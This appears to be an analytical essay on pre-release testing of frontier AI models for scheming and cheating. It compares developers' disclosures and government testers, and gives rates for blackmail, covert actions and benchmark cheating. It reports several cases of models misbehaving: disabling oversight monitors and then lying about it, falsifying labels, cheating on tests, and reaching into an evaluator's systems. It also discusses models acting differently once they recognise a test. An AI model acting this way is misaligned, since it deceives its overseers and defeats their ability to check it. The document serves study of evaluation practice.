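AI Lab Watch is largely right about MASK, although honesty matters in itself and a model that lies easily is harder to supervise. MASK tests what a model says in a single answer, while a scheming test gives a model tools, a longer task and something to gain, and examines what it does. A model can disable a monitor without stating anything false, and a model that plays the press officer as instructed may lie on MASK without having any plan of its own. Telling a model to be honest can also improve its MASK score without changing what it does when it finds a reason to act covertly.

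Meta's results for Muse Spark and its rivals illustrate the difference. The table sets MASK beside the benchmark based on Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

| Model | Honest answers on MASK | Harmful actions to protect its goal or itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 89.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1% | 51.5% |

Muse Spark scores almost the same as GPT-5.4 on MASK and slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6. On the other test, it caused harm in nearly half the samples, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Four models are too few to establish how closely the two tests are related, and the second test is artificial too. But the results do show that a model can do well on MASK and badly in a situation where misbehaviour is rewarded.

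### An outside audit of Grok without a result

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's testing before release as largely similar to that for Grok 4.

In its next card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026), xAI went further, stating that it gave outside testers an early version of the model to test whether it refused harmful requests, a matter of misuse, and to audit its "deceptive and scheming behaviors". xAI does not name the testers, describe their methods or report what they found in the audit.

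xAI disclosed even less about Grok's audit than Google did about Gemini 3 Pro's, since Google at least reported that its unnamed testers had found deception. Grok's auditors may have found nothing, found a serious problem that xAI then fixed, or given no verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can therefore conclude that Grok was tested for scheming, but not that it passed.

xAI did publish results from an audit of its own, using a tool it built from Anthropic's Petri. One part tests whether Grok acts against the people it works for without being asked. Grok 4.20 acted against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, down from 22% and 12% for Grok 4.1. It mentioned being tested in 9% of cases across all the audits.

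These are more informative than a MASK score, but they measure how often Grok takes drastic action on moral grounds. In xAI's examples, the people in charge are doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, and the model has many ways to intervene, which some readers would want it to do. A low rate therefore doesn't show how often Grok would deceive its users to reach a goal of its own. Grok 4.20 had also become more obedient to system prompts. As a side effect, when a system prompt encouraged misuse, it complied in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1.

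Later cards have less on misalignment. The behaviour section of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists tests of bias, honesty and sycophancy. The same section of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August under the company's new trading name, lists only honesty and sycophancy. The audit for sabotage and the measure of evaluation awareness are gone.

xAI has also changed its honesty test, and now uses a version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. Grok 4.6 lied 1.9% of the time on this version, and Grok 4.5 lied 0.67% of the time. The new grading is defensible, because a model playing a press officer who lies on instruction is a poor example of a deceptive AI. But readers cannot compare these figures with the 27% that xAI reported for Grok 4.20 on its earlier version of MASK, because the apparent drop of more than 90% could come largely from the change in grading.

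SpaceXAI thanks 14 outside partners for helping to measure Grok 4.6. Nearly all of them ran benchmarks of useful skills such as coding, office work, law and engineering. One, Scale AI, tested whether the model refused questions about radiological and nuclear weapons. The company can evidently arrange outside testing on a large scale, and chose to focus it almost entirely on useful skills.

Grok 4.7 followed in September 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger model trained with more emphasis on problems that take many hours. The safety part covers refusals, attempts to get round safeguards, hacking and biology, but not deception or sabotage. An agent that works unattended for hours has more chances to hide what it did, so testing for deception and sabotage matters more for this model than for a chatbot. Since the release, Gray Swan has included Grok 4.7 in its public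 tests of how often AI agents cheat.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral

Four other developers have almost no public record of outside testing before release. They are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM), and the French company Mistral. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned any such testing. For the other three, there was no public mention of any as of June 2026. They may have had private tests, but outsiders cannot use the results.

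These companies let people download many of their models, so outsiders can test them after release without permission. The American government's testers at CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models, ran them on their own servers and published an evaluation in September 2025. They found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

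None of these evaluations tests for scheming. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction is insecure, but it isn't pursuing a goal of its own, and a model that answers dangerous questions isn't hiding anything. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, focused on capability and censorship. Chinese models may be much less resistant to misuse than American ones, but CAISI's results don't show whether they deceive or sabotage more.

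Other outsiders have tested directly for misalignment. In 2025, Anthropic ran its artificial blackmail scenario on models from several developers. In the same version of the test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail 79% of the time, compared with 80% for xAI's Grok 3 and 96% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.

Chinese institutions also do such work. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of Chinese and American models that included strategic deception and scheming as one of its seven areas. In that area, it placed most models in its "green" zone, where routine precautions are enough, and some reasoning models in the "yellow" zone, where stronger safeguards are needed. CAISI's public reports on Chinese models, by contrast, did not cover scheming. But the laboratory tested models that were already available, and its results did not appear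 as outside findings in the developers' cards.

### Why outsiders rarely test these models first

Cost is an obstacle for the smaller companies, but it is a poor explanation for Alibaba or xAI, which can afford to train some of the largest models in the world. METR and government institutes could also do some of the testing for free, although they have limited capacity.

Every developer cares about secrecy, but OpenAI and Anthropic still let outsiders test their models before release. A company that plans to let everyone download a model a few weeks later has even less to keep secret, apart from the timing of the release.

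National rivalry makes outside testing before release harder for Chinese companies. DeepSeek has little reason to give an unreleased model to a US agency that describes the company's products as a security risk, and Apollo and UK AISI work closely with DeepSeek's Western competitors. A Chinese institute could test the models instead, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's study shows, though readers abroad might doubt its independence. National rivalry does not explain xAI's situation and explains little of Mistral's.

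The best argument for testing a model after release is that outsiders can download it. They can then study its internals, read its full chain of thought, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments, without a deadline or a company lawyer's approval. Charnock and colleagues include much of this in their highest level of access. For research, it is often more useful than three days of access to GPT-6 Astra.

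Testing an open-weight model only after release is worse for safety, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. If testers find in the second month that a model sabotages its users' work, the company can publish a corrected version, but the old one will stay in circulation. Testing also depends on outsiders choosing to do it, and they tend to study the most famous models, so a new version of GLM or a small Mistral model may never be tested for scheming. The argument that outsiders can test a model once its weights are public does not apply to closed models such as Grok 4.7 or Muse Spark.

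The remaining explanation is that these developers are under no strong obligation to use outside testers or publish their findings. Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai all signed the Seoul commitments, but these do not require outside testing. xAI is the clearest case. It is rich, American and keeps its leading models closed, so cost, international rivalry and downloadable weights cannot explain why it doesn't publish findings. It had outsiders audit Grok 4.20 for scheming, but it had no reason to publish a result that might embarrass it, since competitors who publish such results get headlines about deceptive AI.

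## Government testers: unpublished US results and a British institute left out

xAI never published the outcome of its scheming audit, but it does let the American government examine its models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do the same, all under agreements with CAISI. No other outside tester has formal early access to so many of the leading American developers, so CAISI could in principle compare their models on equal terms. The public sees very little of what it finds.

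### How CAISI got its access

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda promising it access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The American and British institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together and published a report in November 2024. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 a month later.

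In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, a practice that Charnock and colleagues recommend even for their lowest level of access. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part.

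Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes this as covering every major American lab, though Meta is not among the five companies. The arrangement is also fragile, because the companies take part voluntarily and Congress had passed no law to make the centre permanent when the new agreements were announced.

### What CAISI looks for

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Misalignment is not among the examples, although "such as" means the list is not exhaustive. The wording has barely changed since June 2025, when the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name and listed the same three examples, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in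 AISI Rebrand*.

CAISI's mission statement comes closest to covering misalignment in a passage about foreign models. CAISI is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of America's adversaries, a backdoor being hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A test that can show whether a Chinese coding model secretly plants faults in its users' software should also work on Claude or GPT, but the mission statement doesn't include testing American models this way.

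CAISI's hacking tests may still reveal misalignment by accident, as METR's capability tests did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. CAISI has also published a post on its research blog about models that cheat on agent evaluations.

UK AISI also had a much more serious case, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking evaluation. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published a study of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. The evaluation was meant to measure skill, but it produced one of the year's most important misalignment findings. CAISI tests the hacking skills of models from the same companies and has probably seen some misbehaviour too, but outsiders will learn of it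 only if CAISI or the developer publishes it.

### What CAISI publishes

Most of CAISI's recent public assessments are of Chinese models that anyone can download. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and worked with UK AISI on a report about the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST also lists two recent guidance documents from the centre, one on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people can already do.

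In 2024, when the centre had agreements with two American developers, it helped publish a report on a model from each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It now has agreements with five, but its recent news includes no similar reports, and the public learns less from it about American models than it did in 2024.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. This is consistent with Transformer's report of a June ban on publication. However, the Kimi K3 report came out in July and the guidance has continued, so "stopped publishing" is a fair description only of what has happened to tests of American models.

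Some results reach the public through the companies. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed flaws and attack techniques that American and British government researchers found in their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also mentioned CAISI's testing. But developers choose what to disclose, and CAISI is now in a weaker position than METR, which published its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

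### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for testing them by the beginning of August. The framework is voluntary and covers hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

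On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret, with no sign of when the White House might release it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". His statement doesn't reveal what the government tested, what it found, or whether a model can fail.

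Thirty days is long for outside testing, ten times what Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra, though it is only roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. If the government uses the full period, it will have more time than any other tester, but it publishes nothing about the model.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful to an attacker should stay classified, but objects that the White House is also hiding the framework's criteria, which companies it covers and which "trusted partners" may get early access. Without this information, outsiders cannot rule out that a company won approval through political connections. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework.

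A column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that there is little to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The practical benefit is that the government gets an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking results secret, but it does not explain why the list of participants should be secret too. The argument also implies that the framework was never meant to tell the public whether a model is safe, let alone whether it deceives its users.

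### CAISI moves closer to the White House

The centre's present name comes from another executive order, signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the text, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name, which has an extra S, was in use by 12 October.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as the centre's director after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

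In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

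Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the centre might gain influence and money. It would benefit from both, as its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but such evidence would be very hard to find while the centre publishes almost nothing about American models.

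### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The British institute had been publishing the kind of test results that CAISI left unpublished. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

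In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. When the government lifted the ban some weeks later, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

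Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which follows a Financial Times story, calls this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not explain the decision. At the launch, it said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as fast as possible. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same story, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction.

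Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said this was because the developers are American companies and the White House wants to secure American systems before it shares a model with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

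Limiting early access makes sense for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, because each extra organisation with access is another place from which the model or its discoveries could leak, and American agencies need time to repair whatever it finds. But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which seems to contradict a policy that covers every new model. The British tests fit the policy if the American tests of Astra finished first. In that case the policy only sets the order of testing, and Britain's turn to test Mythos 5.1 did not come before the launch.

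Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that it kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute because of the White House's request, but after the June ban it had strong reason to comply.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, because of its "trusted relationships" with developers. That was accurate, but early access to one developer's model does not replace evidence about another's.

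### What happened after the request

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep testing leading models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the American position and cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" about access to the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

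The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Politico's story was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not show that the institute had regained access to Claude. The table lists what is publicly known about each model.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it? |
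|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, restricted | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Yes, including for sabotage |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes, including for sabotage |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | No access at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September, in stages | Yes, under way by 12 October |
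| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, for hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Unclear |

The British institute clearly kept its access to OpenAI's models, but its access to Claude is harder to judge. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in late September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. That would fit Opus 5.5, released three days earlier, but Mint and Stan mention only a Mythos model, and British ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

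As of late November, UK AISI's list of publications had no post on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. This is only weak evidence that the institute did not test Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, because many of its alignment results for Claude have appeared in Anthropic's system cards rather than its own posts. Fable 5.2 is the more important case because it came out four weeks after Narayan's announcement. If the institute did not test it, the promised access did not extend to Anthropic's main public model.

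### The effect on evidence about Claude

The White House request was about hacking and national security, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone in Washington was considering tests for sabotage or deception. But UK AISI does both security and alignment testing, needs the model for either, and had become the main outside tester of Claude's alignment. Leaving it out for security reasons therefore also removed the tester most likely to notice if Mythos 5.1 sabotaged safety research.

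In UK AISI's harder sabotage test, Mythos 5 had done worst of all the Claude models and Opus 5 best. Mythos 5.1 could have been closer to either, but UK AISI, which had discovered the problem, had no chance to check before the launch.

Other testing could partly fill the gap left by UK AISI. Anthropic can run similar tests itself, and American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, though CAISI concentrates on other risks and would be unlikely to publish its results. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, UK AISI could have tested that model as an ordinary customer. But customers can use a model only after its release, and they lack the deeper access that UK AISI has used in its tests of Claude.

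The same thing could happen again with any model that is unusually good at hacking. Governments have the most reason to restrict such a model, and it would also do the most damage if misaligned. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An American auditor might avoid the problem UK AISI had with Mythos 5.1 if its job includes looking for misalignment and it is free to publish what it finds.

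## What uneven testing does to comparisons between model families

The number of misalignment findings that outsiders have reported for Claude, GPT or Grok mostly reflects how often outsiders tested each family, so it is a poor guide to which one schemes more. Of the 16 system cards on Apollo's list in early August 2026, 12 were for OpenAI releases, three for Anthropic releases and one for a Meta release.

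Apollo Research sums up each card's results in a sentence or two. Five of the 12 OpenAI summaries describe models that deceived, schemed or falsified something (o1-preview, o1, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). A sixth, for GPT-5.4, mentions only low rates. Two of Anthropic's three summaries describe such behaviour. OpenAI therefore looks worst by number of findings, but Anthropic looks worst by share of tests, at 67% against 42%. Meta has no findings by this count, because the summary for Muse Spark mentions only its evaluation awareness and not the covert actions Apollo found. Google and xAI have none because they are not on the list.

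Even identical models would have different numbers of bad results if some were tested more than others. Suppose each test independently has a 30% chance of a bad result. A developer with 12 tests then has a 99% chance of at least one, compared with 66% for a developer with three tests and 30% for a developer with one test.

Apollo's list covers only one tester. The Future of Life Institute compared nine developers using evidence up to June 2026, and its table lists named outside testers who checked for misalignment before release at four of them: UK AISI for Anthropic, and Apollo for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI is a fifth only if we count the unnamed auditors of Grok 4.20.

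### Three places to lose a finding

Suppose a model really does deceive its users in some situations. For the public to learn this from an outside test in the system card, an outsider has to get access, the tests have to reveal the deception, and the card has to report it. The chance of all three is:

P(finding in the card) = P(access) × P(detection given access) × P(publication given detection)

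Because the terms multiply, one low value is enough to keep most findings out of the cards. Suppose two companies' models are equally deceptive. The first company gives outside testers access 90% of the time, they detect the deception 80% of the time, and it publishes everything they find, so the chance of a published finding is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 72%. The second gives access half the time, has equally good testers and publishes 30% of what they find, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12%. Over many releases, the more open company would have six times as many published findings.

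The same numbers determine how much a reader can learn from a card that reports no deception. If the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that each company's model is deceptive, and neither card reports deception, the probability should fall to 22% for the first company but only to 47% for the second, assuming the tests never produce false alarms. When a company rarely gives access or publishes findings, a card that reports no deception is very weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

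Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the main cases show where findings were lost or could have been.

| Model | Outside tester for misalignment | Access | Time | Rates published | Control over the text | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo | Early snapshot | Not stated | By Apollo, four weeks later | Anthropic's card included Apollo's assessment | None, the finding came out |
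| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo, UK AISI | Early versions | Under two weeks for Apollo, three working days for UK AISI | None from Apollo | Apollo co-wrote the summary of its testing | Detection |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None known | UK AISI had none at launch | – | – | – | Access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | Before release | Not stated | None in July | OpenAI had the final say | Detection or publication |
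| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, UK AISI | Near-final version for Apollo | Three days for Apollo | For one of Apollo's six environments, and for UK AISI's simulated attacks | OpenAI had the final say | Detection |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unnamed in Google's report | Similar earlier version | Not stated | None | Google wrote the account | Publication |
| Muse Spark | Apollo | Before wide use inside Meta | Not stated | For some tests | Meta wrote the account | Detection |
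| Grok 4.20 | Unnamed | Early version | Not stated | None | xAI wrote the account | Publication |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Mistral models | None known | None known | – | – | – | Access |

Some of these placements are debatable. Google published a deception finding without giving a rate, and Apollo detected misbehaviour in Muse Spark, although the published rates may be too low.

The table also shows that developers would need to fix different problems. More days of testing would have helped with Opus 4.6 and Astra, but not with Grok 4.20, whose auditors may have had plenty of time.

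### How many runs a tester needs

Whether a tester detects misbehaviour depends partly on how often they repeat the test. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

GPT-6 Astra's falsified labels are a good example because OpenAI gave both the rate (0.17%) and the number of runs (10,000). With 100 runs, Apollo would have had only a 16% chance of seeing any false labels, so a tester who stopped there would probably have reported, honestly, that Astra never falsified one. The chance rises to 82% with 1,000 runs and almost 100% with 10,000. Reaching 95% takes about 1,760 runs.

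The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour when a tester sees none. After n clean runs, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n (the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%). A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3%. Apollo's 20,000 clean control runs, where prompts explained the harm of false labels, put the limit for that version of the task at 0.015%. Readers can't work out this limit from a system card that reports "no instances" without the number of runs.

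More runs help only if the test contains a situation in which the model misbehaves. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36% of runs on the same task, so ten runs would have had a 99% chance of catching it. If Apollo missed this in July, a lack of runs was not the reason.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, an assumption that has become much weaker. In a superficial check in June 2025, Apollo Research found that models recognised a test and took this into account in under 1% of cases. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in at least 41.1% of Apollo's samples. If a model behaves well because it knows it is in a test, 10,000 more runs of the same test will only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

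### Why the missing results are not a random sample

There are good reasons to think the gaps in the record are related to what the missing tests would have found. If they are, comparisons between model families could favour some developers, whereas unrelated gaps would only make the comparisons less precise.

The four developers with named outside misalignment testers have the four highest overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, from 2.66 for Anthropic down to 1.32 for Meta. The other five score between 0.33 and 0.88. This comparison is slightly circular, because outside testing is one of the index's 37 indicators, but most of the others cover different matters, such as governance and whistleblower protection. If companies that neglect safety in general also train less trustworthy models, the missing results would be worse than the published ones.

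But some of the missing results could be better than the published ones. A small Mistral model may lack the skill to carry out a deception over many steps, so a test might find less scheming in it than in Claude or GPT.

A model's behaviour also affects whether testing produces a result and whether that result is published. Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised its tests, so the models best at spotting tests are the most likely to have no result. A company that controls a system card's text has more reason to leave out an embarrassing finding than a flattering one. A model that does badly enough may never be released, like GPT-6.1 Astra, and then there may be no card.

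Since these effects push in different directions, nobody can correct for them by adding a fixed amount to the published results. A safer approach is to work out the full range that the missing results allow. Suppose outsiders test models from four of nine developers and find some behaviour in models from all four. The share of developers whose models behave this way could then be anywhere from 44%, if none of the other five have such models, to 100%, if all five do. The real situation for deception is close to this, since outsiders have reported some form of it in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Muse models.

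If only two of the four had shown the behaviour, the range would run from 2/9 to 7/9. The range is always five-ninths wide because five of the nine developers are untested. One published audit of Grok would narrow it to four-ninths, while ten more tests of OpenAI's models would not change its width. The range also doesn't determine how the developers rank, because any of the five untested ones could have the most deceptive models or the least.

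### The same test for several families, 2024 and 2025

Studies that give the same test to models from several developers avoid much of this problem. An early example is Apollo's December 2024 study of six models. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) explains that, to scheme, a model must have a goal, know that its developers oppose the goal and are watching, and conclude that it should therefore undermine them. In its study, Apollo supplied the goal and the knowledge, then tested whether the models would draw the conclusion.

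In one test, the model is a traffic planner instructed to put public transport first. While reading its files, it finds a message in which the developers say they care more about general traffic, monitor the model, and will shut it off if it doesn't do what they want. Claude 3 Opus sometimes switched off the monitoring before continuing its task, and Llama 3.1 also disabled oversight in some runs. When Apollo questioned them afterwards, both usually admitted it, while OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of cases.

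Apollo published the study on 5 December 2024, the same day as OpenAI's card for o1. At that point its results had appeared only in OpenAI's cards, so someone who relied on system cards would have thought scheming was a fault of OpenAI's models. The study shows that Claude and Llama models also schemed. That impression was still partly right, because o1 was much more persistent in its lies than the Claude and Llama models.

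In June 2025 Apollo Research repeated these tests on newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. More capable models schemed more on average, but the results varied widely by task. In several cases a newer model schemed significantly less than an older one on some tasks and significantly more on others. A model family's rank would therefore have depended on which tasks Apollo included.

Apollo then worked with OpenAI on a broader set of tests, which OpenAI described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, measured covert actions, the kind of concealment Apollo later found in Muse Spark. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After the models were trained on principles against scheming, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

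The researchers also found problematic behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which is good evidence that it was not limited to one company's models. But OpenAI's announcement gives rates only for OpenAI's own models, so readers can't use it to rank the four models. The announcement also describes an experiment that makes low rates harder to trust. A model schemed more when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from its reasoning, and less when they inserted such thoughts.

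### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the external safety filters switched off by both companies. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A Claude model acted as an automated auditor, inventing situations and playing the users. A second Claude model scored the conversations, almost always blind to which model it was judging. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

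Neither family came out ahead. Anthropic's staff judged o3 at least as well aligned as their own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. The result for o4-mini is less clear, since the summary groups it with o3 but a later passage ranks it below Claude on many measures. Every model occasionally tried to expose wrongdoing by its operators, Claude Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest.

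This result was very different from the press coverage at the time. Claude Opus 4 had made headlines for deception and blackmail a few weeks earlier, while GPT-4.1, which did worse than Claude on misuse, had not. OpenAI had not published a safety report for GPT-4.1.

Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparisons. They knew their own models better and had more access to them, and they could not use tests that rely on private reasoning. The average scores also depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, which may have put them at a disadvantage against OpenAI's reasoning models.

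OpenAI also tested for scheming in its half of the exchange. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, and the average across all models was below 25%. OpenAI found another source of error when it tested resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to produce forbidden content). Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the transcripts, OpenAI staff concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader, which often marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the prompts are identical, if the grader suits one company's style better.

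### Tests of cheating in 2026

Most of the newer comparisons measure cheating, where a model completes a task in a way that its instructions or common sense rule out. Cheating differs from scheming because it doesn't have to involve a hidden goal, but it is still a misalignment finding. Testers can often provoke it without telling the model to pursue a goal at all costs.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. When the institute accidentally made one task impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system. When UK AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

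The Next Web's headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* is accurate, but all five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The result can't show whether those companies' models cheat more than Grok or Gemini, though a reader who sees only OpenAI and Anthropic in the article could easily assume they do.

In September, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) published a broader comparison, *CheatBench*, which tested nine agents from seven developers on ten kinds of task. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, plants a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines what counts as cheating. For example, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photo was taken, but the image data mentions a file that contains the coordinates. The agent is cheating if it tries to open the file, but not if it only notices the mention.

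The table gives the overall cheating score, which averages all ten categories, and the results for four of them.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 25% | 0% |
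| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 100% | 15% |

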